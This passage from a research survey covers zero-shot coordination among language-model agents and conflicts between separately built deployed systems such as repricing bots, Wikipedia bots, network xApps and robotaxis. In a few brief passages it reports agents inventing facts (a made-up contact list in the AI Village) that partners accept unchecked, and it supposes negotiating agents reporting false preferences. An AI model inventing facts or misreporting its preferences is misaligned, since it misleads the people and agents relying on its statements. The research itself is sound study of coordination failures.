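Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found a much clearer relationship with ability. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve when it has all the information, then split the information between two agents. They define the "tax" as a model's solo score minus the score of two copies working together. Among 11 models, the weakest lost about half of their solo success and the strongest lost much less. Losses were largest on puzzles about routes and space.

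In many failed conversations, an agent invented a fact or never asked its partner for one it needed. In others, one agent proposed an answer before combining both halves of the information, and its partner accepted without checking. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each of these four lapses and recovered about 38% of the lost score, so the models could avoid some of the lapses when told to.

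The two studies measure different skills. The maze puzzles require agents to build a shared understanding of a problem, while Yadav and colleagues' game mostly requires them to pass on what others request. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, o3 was a strong partner in the mazes but one of the worst at sharing information in the game.

Sun and colleagues also tested three mixed pairs, each combining the weak GPT-4.1-nano with a much stronger model. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5 scored 0.93 with a copy of itself. Together they averaged 0.73 over both speaking orders, above the 0.64 midpoint of those two scores. The other two mixed pairs also beat their midpoints. Agents with clashing conventions would do worse together than either does with a copy of itself, as in Hanabi. These pairs showed no sign of that, but they could talk, and one partner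 was strong enough to lead.

### Cat and Dog without a conversation

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could not converse with each other. Their main test was the hidden-animal game with Alice and Bob that also illustrates off-belief learning, though the payoffs were somewhat different. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob sees only a light bulb. Both players receive every reward and penalty.

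| Player | Choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

With either code for the light, a pair that has agreed on it scores 10 every time. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on nothing, and Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability $q$. If he guesses, their expected score is

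$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

With two equally plausible codes, $q$ is one half and the expected score is 0, so a cautious Bob would decline to guess and they would score 0.5. If Alice removes the wall instead, she loses 5 points and Bob gains 10 by guessing correctly, so they score 5 whatever code either has in mind. The light is better only if $q$ is above 0.75. Strangers have no grounds for that much confidence, so Alice should remove the wall, even though a practiced pair would score twice as much.

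Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. Most of the models still used the light.

In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that turning on a light is an active warning, so "on" naturally means dog. It did not consider declining to guess. Because both arguments are reasonable, an agent could not use either one to predict what its partner would do.

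Gemini 3 Pro did well with copies of itself because it used its code consistently. Many models had no consistent code to share. When Hayler and colleagues put the same decision to each model 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not learn which animal it was from the light. Paired copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored −0.75 on average. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall when playing Alice and, when playing Bob, declined to guess if they saw only the light.

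The wording of the game also changed the models' choices. When "on" and "off" became "red" and "blue", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the rules into German changed the choices again. The payoffs were identical in every version, so an agent that reasoned only from them would have acted the same way each time.

Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model that consistently picked the same code as the natural one could have used this information to score 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and mostly turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. The prompt made it act more as though a shared code existed, but did not supply one.

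### When the payoffs point to an answer

Copies of a language model can coordinate without negotiating when the task favors one answer. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had robots on a grid choose separate destinations. The robots exchanged their rankings of the destinations once. If two chose the same one, each asked its own copy of the same language model which robot should have it. The prompt stated that the other robots were using identical models.

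In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team finishes in 5 steps if robot 2 takes G, but in 8 if robot 1 does, because robot 2 then has to walk to H. Both copies can work this out from the same table of distances, and both chose robot 2 to take G.

Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and Gemma 4 12B did so in 99%. Llama 3.1 8B agreed in only 61%. Most conflicts involved two robots, so naming one at random would produce agreement half the time.

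A fixed rule that always favors the lowest-numbered robot would guarantee agreement, but here it would choose the 8-step plan. All seven language models tested had a shorter average finishing time than that rule. In Cat and Dog, agents can't choose a code by calculating which is better, because both give a reward of 10. Sinishaw and colleagues used only copies of the same model, so their experiment doesn't show whether two different models would weigh the distances the same way.

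### Programs written in one attempt

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that play both roles, Alice and Bob. A program can use the same code for both, so it should do well when paired with itself. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog before and after the researchers added written principles to the prompt.

| Program's partner | Without principles | With principles |
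|---|---|---|
| Itself | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Another program by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| A program by a different model | −0.51 | 4.46 |

The averages hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 9.17 with copies of themselves but −7.50 with one another, so the model had written programs with opposite codes. GPT-5.2's programs scored 9.54 with one another but −3.03 with those of other models, so a developer who tested them only against GPT-5.2's own separate runs would have seen almost no problem.

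Many programs relied on alphabetical or numerical order. One line of reasoning put cat before dog and on before off, then matched the first items, so "on" meant cat. Another treated off as 0 and on as 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Such habits sometimes helped. In a small card game with two equally good codes, most programs matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 when paired. A method that ignored the names would have played safe and scored 8. In the original version of the game, only the reverse code earns the full 10 every time. The alphabetical habit conflicted with that code, and the average for different models fell to 6.48.

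### Written principles for strangers

The written principles that improved play in Cat and Dog rule out any plan that uses a signaling code that could be swapped for an equally good one, or that gives interchangeable players roles that could be reversed. Other-play discourages such choices during training, while here the model has to recognize the symmetry itself.

In a later run with four models, every pairing scored exactly 5 when both agents had these principles. Without the principles, the pairings' average scores ranged from −1 to 7, over only five games each. Showing the models worked examples from other games was much less reliable than stating the principles.

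Developers would need to agree to use the principles, but in Cat and Dog they would help even if only one player followed them. If only Alice does, she removes the wall, and any competent Bob can then name the animal. If only Bob does, he can only decline to guess, but this still avoids the risk of losing 10.

The principles hurt performance in games where a convention could form during play. Over ten rounds of a similar game, always taking the safe option earns 50, while a pair that settles on a code early can approach 100. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the principles and 50 with them, because they stopped trying to form a code. In another game, two agents must cross a fragile bridge one at a time. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed at this more often with the principles, because each waited for the other to step on first.

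An automated search produced a shorter rule: agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the hand-written principles for copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, but gave only modest gains when the paired programs were written by different models.

Newer models did not consistently play Cat and Dog better. Gemini 3 Pro had always relied on the light, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning setting but removed it 74% of the time at the highest. For two smaller models, more reasoning tended to lower the score because it more often led them to assume that a shared code existed.

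### Coding agents that test their own policies

At the end of November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reported far better results with newer models and a different way of working. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run programs. The study gave each agent a description of a game and told it to write a policy that would score well with independently written partners. Then the agent worked as follows:

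1. It wrote a program for every role in the game.
2. It ran games in which the program played with itself.
3. It recorded what it was trying to improve, changed the program and ran more games.
4. Within two hours, it selected the version that it expected to do best with strangers.

The agent had no access to the internet, the game's source code or any other agent's work. Each run began in a fresh session with differently worded instructions, so that a policy couldn't succeed just because two agents had read the same prompt. The finished programs played without further help from a language model. Their rules were fixed, though each program could store its observations.

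The table compares two models' programs with the best of six conventional training methods in each kitchen of OvercookedV2, the redesigned cooking game. In all the scores with strangers, the partners come from separate runs of the same method or model.

| Kitchen | Best conventional method, with strangers | GPT-6 Astra: itself / strangers | Claude Fable 5.1: itself / strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
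| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

The results in the Test-Time Protocol kitchens are the most striking, because cooks there have to settle on a signal during the game. Many of the programs signaled a convention, detected when the partner departed from it, and then tried another. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play had failed to produce this behavior.

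In Yokai, a card game about tracking what a partner knows, the programs also scored highest with unfamiliar partners. In the nine-card version that requires memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 across separate runs and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people. The programs have an advantage over people here because they can store every card they have seen.

The agents received feedback only from self-play, but some went beyond playing with copies of themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own small set of alternative partners and tested candidate policies against them, much as researchers build a set of partners for fictitious co-play.

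### Different families and new kitchens

Separate runs of one model are still similar to each other, so the study paired programs written by different models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. In every tested version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai, these mixed pairs beat the best cross-play scores that conventional methods had achieved between their own runs. The best mixed pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some other pairs scored lower than in self-play, so the programs weren't fully interchangeable.

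The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which no model could have seen in training. In Block Grid, agents trained by self-play scored 90 with their own partners and 31 with unfamiliar ones, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 with copies of themselves and 66 with one another. In Pipeline Cook, the self-play agents scored 80 with their own partners and 36 with unfamiliar ones, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 81 with copies of themselves and 77 with one another. A developer who compared only self-play scores would have preferred the conventionally trained agent in Block Grid and seen almost no difference in Pipeline Cook.

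Weaker models did worse with unfamiliar partners in the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen. Across separate runs, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's averaged 53, compared with 155 for GPT-6 Astra's.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from the age of the models. Hayler and colleagues' main coding experiment used GPT-5.2 and models of a similar age, each writing a program in one attempt. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* includes a test of newer models under the same restriction. Without running any games, GPT-6 Astra wrote policies that beat the best conventional method when paired with unfamiliar partners in nine of ten tasks, all except Hanabi.

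Repeatedly refining the programs also helped them work with unfamiliar partners. Across three models and ten tasks, the refined programs did better than the agents' first versions in all 30 comparisons, and better than programs written from a single prompt in 25. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 88 with a single prompt to 174 after refinement, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 151 to 191. The coding software alone wasn't enough, since the first versions written with it usually did worse than the single-prompt programs.

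The tests differ too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which seldom removed the wall in Cat and Dog, also wrote programs for the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, where a cook can give up points to display the recipe. Its single-prompt programs scored exactly 130, both with themselves and with one another. Displaying the recipe loses 5 points when a dish is worth 20 or −20, while removing the wall loses 5 when a guess is worth 10 or −10. By the same calculation as before, a private signal is worth the risk in the kitchen only if the partner's probability of understanding it is above 0.875, compared with 0.75 in Cat and Dog. This makes displaying the recipe an easier choice than removing the wall. Planning a whole program may also encourage more caution than choosing one action at a time. Neither study separates these explanations, and the newer one didn't test its coding agents on Cat and Dog.

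The stated objective can't explain the disagreement, because both studies told the models to aim for high scores with independently developed partners. Changing the objective did have a large effect within the newer study. The researchers repeated the OvercookedV2 experiment with instructions to maximize self-play scores and kept whichever version scored highest with itself. Stronger models then scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and play with unfamiliar partners. They were better at finding specialized conventions that worked only with their own copies.

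Greater general ability therefore improved whichever result the developer had asked for. A company may well ask a coding agent to get the best performance from the company's own fleet of agents. A stronger model would probably do this better, but the resulting agents could be worse partners for another company's agents.

### Conventions from shared training data

Language models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public text during pretraining. They may therefore pick up the same conventions about what a signal means or who should go first. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could then work together partly because the two models share these conventions, even though the models have never interacted.

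The researchers checked whether the models simply remembered the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe the difficulty each one poses, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six. Both models wrote excellent policies and did well in the new kitchens, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the scores.

General habits are harder to rule out. A model can have no memory of a kitchen and still agree with another model about which counter is the obvious place to leave an onion. Hayler and colleagues' card game shows how much a habit like matching A with 1 can contribute. Like focal points, such habits help agents coordinate, but only with partners that have the same background, as the Rainbow agents in Hanabi showed.

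Hanabi allows a comparison with a partner of a different origin, the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group conventions, a published set of rules that many human players use to interpret hints. When the coding agents received no conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 19.43 with one another but 12.09 with the bot. Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 19.50 and 14.87. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so it isn't simply a weak player. Whatever the models shared helped them less with a partner that used specific human conventions.

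The researchers then gave the agents a written description of the basic H-group conventions and told them that their partners would follow it.

| Model | With the bot, no conventions supplied | With the bot, conventions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

The stronger models could already recall most of these conventions when asked. They had lacked a reason to expect their partner to use them, and perhaps help in applying them, since they made more mistakes on worked examples than on definitions. GPT-5.6 Luna could not turn the rules into a working program, and its self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it tried.

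Giving an agent the conventions helps only if its partner follows them too. With bots trained on records of human games, Claude Fable 5.1's average score fell slightly, from 19.34 to 18.17, when it used the H-group rules.

The programs also scored lower in Hanabi than the best neural networks do with their own kind. To combine the strengths of both, the researchers trained a network in self-play and added a penalty for departing from a coding agent's program:

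$$L = L_{SP} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(u_{\text{code}})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $L_{SP}$ is the usual self-play loss, and $\pi(u_{\text{code}})$ is the probability the network gives to the action the program would take. The penalty is small when this probability is high. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2, which still allowed the network to improve on the program.

Guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, these networks averaged 24.28 in self-play and 24.14 when paired across separate runs. They scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the bot scores with itself. The networks became skilled through self-play, and the written conventions determined which of many possible codes they learned.

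## Encounters between deployed systems built by different organisations

In OvercookedV2, researchers arranged every meeting between programs by different models, scored it and could run it again. Deployed systems meet without anyone planning it, and investigators have to reconstruct what happened from price listings, edit logs or phone videos. In the best-documented early cases, on Amazon and Wikipedia, the agents were simple programs that followed rules written by people and did no learning. These cases show how separately built agents can fail together, but not what training adds to the problem.

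### Two repricing rules on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a biologist tried to buy a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at about $35, but the only two new copies were listed at well over a million dollars each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how both prices climbed and explains why.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

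$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The prices rose by almost 27% a day. On 18 April the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Under the same two rules, the price would have taken about 51 rounds to return to its peak. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price at $237.19 on 23 April. The two multipliers don't produce that figure from $106.23, so at least one seller had probably changed a rule or a price again.

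Either rule makes sense if the other seller's price is fixed. Profnath's rule would then set a price slightly below the rival's and leave it there. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup. Because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% was enough to make both prices rise without limit.

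Testing each rule against a copy of itself would have revealed the danger in bordeebook's rule but not in profnath's. Two sellers using profnath's rule would cut their prices by 0.17% at every change, which looks like mild competition. If both used bordeebook's rule, prices would rise by 27% at every change, so bordeebook could have found the problem without testing against profnath's program. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral.

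The prices are unusually well documented because Eisen worked out the pattern and then saw it hold for a week, but the sellers' reasons remain a guess. This failure also differed from the high prices that learning agents reach together, because those prices raised profits, whereas nobody was likely to pay millions for either copy of this book.

### Wikipedia's bots

Many volunteers write Wikipedia's editing bots, which fix links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive work. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots also made far more edits than people did, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Tsvetkova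 and colleagues thought the clashes probably arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined the purpose of edits in which one bot reverted another and disagreed that such edits necessarily show conflict. Suppose page A redirects to an article titled B, and an editor renames the article C. A bot then points A to C. If another editor later restores the old title, a second bot points A back to B, and the log shows one bot undoing another's work. Xqbot and DarknessBot did this, months apart, for the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Both ran the same open-source code and were updating the redirect after people had renamed the article.

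Geiger and Halfaker found that 95.8% of the bot-on-bot reverts they examined were this kind of upkeep, on redirects and links between languages. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real fights. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which might have made them more willing to defend it, but they published their data and code. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves concluded that the fights they observed no longer occurred, because a central database took over the links between languages in 2013.

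The few real conflicts were mostly cases of bots interfering with each other's edits. Mathbot kept lists of mathematics articles and wrote each link in a long form. FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The two bots made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, when somebody noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete part of a reference when it meant to add an archive link. AnomieBOT repaired the reference, CyberBot II broke it again, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. In both cases, the programmers agreed about how the pages should look.

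A third conflict arose from contradictory instructions rather than faulty code. An administrator renamed a category of video games and told Cydebot to move the articles, but left in place the old instruction that RussBot was reading. Each bot followed its instructions and reversed the other's edits.

Wikipedia had more oversight than Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested. On the English edition, a committee must approve a bot before it may edit articles, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. Administrators could therefore end a conflict between bots quickly once somebody had reported it. But the committee had approved the bots one task at a time, and the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot still lasted two and a half years.

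### Control apps in mobile networks

Mobile networks raise the same problem with trained agents. The Open RAN approach lets a network operator install control applications, called xApps, from several vendors on one controller. xApps adjust settings such as transmission power every 10 milliseconds to one second. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors typically design, train and validate xApps in isolation and rarely test them together.

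The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, distinguishes three types of conflict. The examples come from *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025).

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Apps request incompatible values for the same setting | One raises transmission power to reach the edge of a cell, while another lowers it to reduce interference with neighboring cells |
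| Indirect | Apps change different settings that affect the same measure of performance | One shifts the border between cells to balance their loads, while another tilts the antenna and so moves the border too |
| Implicit | Apps have different settings and different targets, and the link between them is not evident | One switches off radio units to save energy, while another needs their capacity for heavy users |

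Engineers use "conflict" here for any clash between apps, even if their goals aren't opposed, so the term includes much of what is elsewhere called interference. Fang and colleagues give a clear example of an implicit conflict. Two apps each learn to keep a network within a power limit. When they run together, one steers more users to a particular station and the other boosts that station's power to serve them. Total power can then exceed the limit, although neither app broke it when running alone.

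Cinemre and colleagues measured an indirect conflict in a simulated network with four radio units and 16 moving users. One app learned how much power to put on each block of radio spectrum, and the other learned which user should get each block. Both were trained to transmit as much data as possible. Each trained for 100,000 episodes while the simulator split the other app's resource equally.

The two apps performed worse together than one app did alone, by 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving users. Sometimes the power app assigned power to a block that the second app had not given to any user. At other times, the second app gave one user many blocks, but the power app gave those blocks little power.

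The apps shared a goal, so opposed interests can't explain the loss. Each app was trained only with the other resource divided equally, so poor state coverage is a likely cause. But Cinemre and colleagues didn't train a pair together for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss joint training would have recovered. One team also built both apps with the same learning method, and products from two vendors might differ more.

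Apps with opposed goals can leave each other worse off. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran an energy-saving app and a throughput app on a wireless network emulator. The throughput app alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second. With both apps running, throughput fell by about half and the network used more spectrum than with the energy-saving app alone, so neither app met its goal. The apps weren't trained. They drew their settings at random around fixed averages, which makes oscillation easy to produce but gives little evidence of how often trained apps would cause it.

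Timing also affects which app prevails. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shared setting keeps whatever value the latest command gave it. Two apps that act equally often can make the setting swing back and forth. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the paper's weighting gives the faster app about 98% of the influence. If both act once a second but one always follows the other by 0.2 seconds, the later app's value is in force 80% of the time. A vendor could therefore gain control of a setting just by sending commands more often.

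All these figures come from simulators and test networks. They show that the mechanism is real, but they don't measure how often it causes customers of a commercial network to lose service.

### A contact list that did not exist

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work toward a common goal. During one project, an agent referred to a contact list it had made up, and the group spent days on it.

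The other cases involved incompatible actions, but here the agents went along with each other too easily because they treated each other's statements as facts. The mistake spread through a message channel, though such a channel would have helped two unfamiliar agents pull the same lever.

Mixing agents from different companies may have played no part in the failure. Sun and colleagues saw the same two lapses when copies of one model solved puzzles together. One agent invented a fact, and its partner accepted a proposal without checking it. Agents from a single company might have been just as ready to look for the list, and might even have been slower to doubt it if copies find the same falsehoods plausible. We can't tell from one episode which of these possibilities is right.

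### Robotaxis on public streets

Robotaxis come closest to a pure case of the problem, since rival companies train their driving software separately and the cars then meet on the same streets. Most of the examples come from Austin, including the three-company standoff of October 2026, the Cybercab caught between two Waymos that November, and another standoff between a Tesla and a Waymo.

The cause is clearest in the November case, because one Waymo visibly turned into the wrong lane. The standoffs have several possible explanations. The companies' cars may follow different conventions about who backs up. Each car may have been reasonably waiting for the other to move. Or the street may have been so tight that two human drivers would also have got stuck. A video that starts after the cars have stopped omits the moves that would help distinguish between these explanations. The logs of all the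 cars involved would show what each one detected and what it predicted the others would do.

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who can help a stuck vehicle, so how long a street stays blocked depends partly on how quickly they respond. A long standoff therefore doesn't necessarily mean the driving software is worse.

Videos can't supply a failure rate either, because people post clips of cars blocking a street but not of a Zoox and a Waymo passing each other without trouble. Without the total number of meetings, three filmed failures could be three in 300, which would be alarming, or three in 300,000, which might be better than human drivers manage. The crash reports that US federal regulators collect from robotaxi companies don't fill the gap, because they cover collisions and omit standoffs in which the vehicles never touch.

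The San Francisco jam of December 2025 involved only Waymos, but encounters between different companies' cars could still be riskier. Where one company has most of the robotaxis, most meetings will be between its own cars, so its jams could outnumber mixed ones even if each mixed meeting were more dangerous. Comparing the two risks would require counting the meetings of each kind as well as the failures.

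### Shared rules, messages and arbiters

One response to these cases is for companies to agree on common rules in advance. If every robotaxi followed the same rule about who reverses out of a narrow street, the companies could keep training their cars separately and the cars would still coordinate. Almost any common rule will do when the parties want the same result, but when their interests differ, companies have a reason to argue about which rule to adopt.

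Message standards let agents announce what they are about to do, but they help only if the messages are true and the receiver can judge whether to believe them. The robots in the RoboCup drop-in games all used one message format, but some broadcast wrong positions for an entire match.

An arbiter goes further by deciding which of the agents' proposed actions take effect. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested one over real radio links, with three phones and two hand-written apps that divided capacity between a priority service and an ordinary one. One app always split the capacity evenly, while the other gave the priority service a share equal to the average of one half and that service's fraction of the phones.

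With one phone on each service, both apps chose 50%, so their conflict did not show. When a third phone joined the priority service, the second app's answer became (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 58%, and the two apps began to overwrite each other every ten seconds. The arbiter rejected the even-splitting app's commands whenever the two apps' commands clashed. Download speeds varied 78% less in ten runs with the arbiter than in ten without it. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but single runs differed by much more than that, so the gain may be due to chance.

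This arbiter resolved the conflict by ignoring one app. Cinemre and colleagues tried a subtler one, a scheduler that learned which app to switch on as traffic and user speed changed. When it could choose only between the two trained apps, the scheduler did better than running both without coordination but worse than running just one. After the researchers added two simple programs that split power or spectrum equally, it did better than every other arrangement they tested. The additions may have helped so much because the scheduler could now pair a trained app with the kind of partner that app had trained with.

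Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) observe in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* that network managers usually resolve a conflict as soon as performance drops, which wastes energy when the network would have recovered unaided. Their system can resolve a conflict, tolerate it, or put off the decision.

### Three ways to settle a dispute over a power grid

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, compared an arbiter with negotiation. In a simulated power grid, one language-model agent tried to keep costs down and another tried to preserve reserves of fuel and battery charge. In the hour they studied, the cost agent's ideal was to run the diesel generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries at 0.34 megawatts. The reserve agent's ideal was to leave the generators off and charge the batteries at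 0.34 megawatts.

The agents settled the dispute in one of three ways. They negotiated directly, worked through a third agent that acted as mediator, or submitted requests to a fixed formula. The formula takes a weighted average of the two requests, and the agents then revise them and try again. The weight of an agent's request is

$$w = \frac{d_0}{d_k}$$

where $d_0$ is the distance from the agent's first request to the latest compromise, and $d_k$ is the distance from its current request to that compromise. An agent that has moved closer therefore counts for more.

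Suppose two agents are setting one device, and the first asks for 0 and the second for 10. The first compromise is 5. If the first agent moves to 2.5 and the second stays at 10, their requests get weights of 2 and 1, and the new compromise is (2 × 2.5 + 10)/3, which is still 5. A plain average would have risen to 6.25, leaving the agent that conceded worse off. With several devices, each agent can concede on the ones that matter least to it, so the compromise can move to a point that suits both better.

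The table shows average success over 20 trials, where 1 is the best possible result for that agent and 0 the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every method did better than splitting the difference. Direct negotiation wasted the least, but its results varied most between trials. Poudel and colleagues report that more structure made the outcomes steadier and fairer, although the mediator left the widest gap between the two agents on average. In one trial, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The formula produced no agreement in ten rounds because the reserve agent would not let the batteries discharge, so the system imposed the last compromise.

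The design can impose a result because all device settings pass through one checkpoint before they reach the equipment, and neither agent can bypass it. This power matters more than the choice of method. The same laboratory also wrote both agents, which both ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and each had a tool for calculating concessions. Agents from two companies might not accept the same procedure, or might report false preferences to get more out of it.

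### Who can make everyone comply

The main objection to shared protocols is that often nobody can impose them on every party. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments of language-model agents by how much common governance they have. In some, one organisation governs all the agents. In others, several organisations agree on rules for a shared platform. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority, and the company that deployed an agent cannot apply many of the available controls.

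The older cases fit the same scale fairly well. A mobile operator owns the controller and can reject any vendor's command. Wikipedia can block a bot. Amazon could have refused to list a book that sellers' programs had priced at 23 million dollars. A public street also has an authority, but it can't inspect and veto each car's next move.

Partial adoption weakens a protocol disproportionately, because both cars in a meeting have to follow it. If half the cars on a street follow it and they meet at random, both cars follow it in only a quarter of meetings. At 90% adoption, both follow it in 81%. A protocol is still more promising for robotaxis than for agents on the open internet, because few companies run robotaxis and a state can set conditions for letting them operate. Human drivers and cars with outdated software would remain outside the protocol.

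An organisation can take some precautions without anyone else's agreement. Either bookseller could have set a maximum price. A robotaxi stuck in a narrow street could wait for a random time and then back up if the way behind it is clear. This rule would work even if the other car never backs up, and two cars using it would seldom start reversing at the same moment. But it would also reward a company whose cars never gave way, because they would always get through first.

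## Tests that could catch these failures before deployment

A company that programs its cars to back up after a random wait needs to test whether the rule works among other companies' cars. Researchers have devised several kinds of test since 2010, when Stone and colleagues described comparing candidate agents by swapping each into an existing team. The tests differ mainly in where the partner agents come from, which largely determines the failures each test can reveal.

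### Cross-play between runs and between methods

The easiest test to run needs only the developer's own agents. The developer trains the same system several times, pairs agents from different runs, and records their scores in a cross-play matrix like the ones Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017. Ten runs give 45 pairs, or 90 if each pair also plays with the roles swapped. If agents do much worse with agents from other runs than with their own training partners, training has either settled some choice arbitrarily or left the agents unprepared for unfamiliar situations. The matrix can't expose a convention that every run shares, which is why the near-identical Rainbow agents in Hanabi looked so compatible. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* therefore calls a high score between runs necessary but not sufficient.

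Pairing agents from different training methods can expose some of these shared conventions. Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of Q-learning in Hanabi, pairing agents with other runs of the same method and with agents trained by the other two methods. SAD agents did worse with agents from the other methods than with other SAD runs. Agents trained with VDN, which treats a team's value as the sum of one value per agent, did better with outsiders, averaging 9.97 with them and 7.70 with other VDN runs. So a low score between runs of the same method doesn't prove that an agent will do even worse with outsiders, though Hu and colleagues took it as a bad sign for such play.

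Yu and colleagues warn that the methods a researcher tests may not represent all the others. A single team trained all the agents in their study. Pairing agents from different developers removes that limitation, but each developer has to give the others some form of access to its agent.

### Held-out populations

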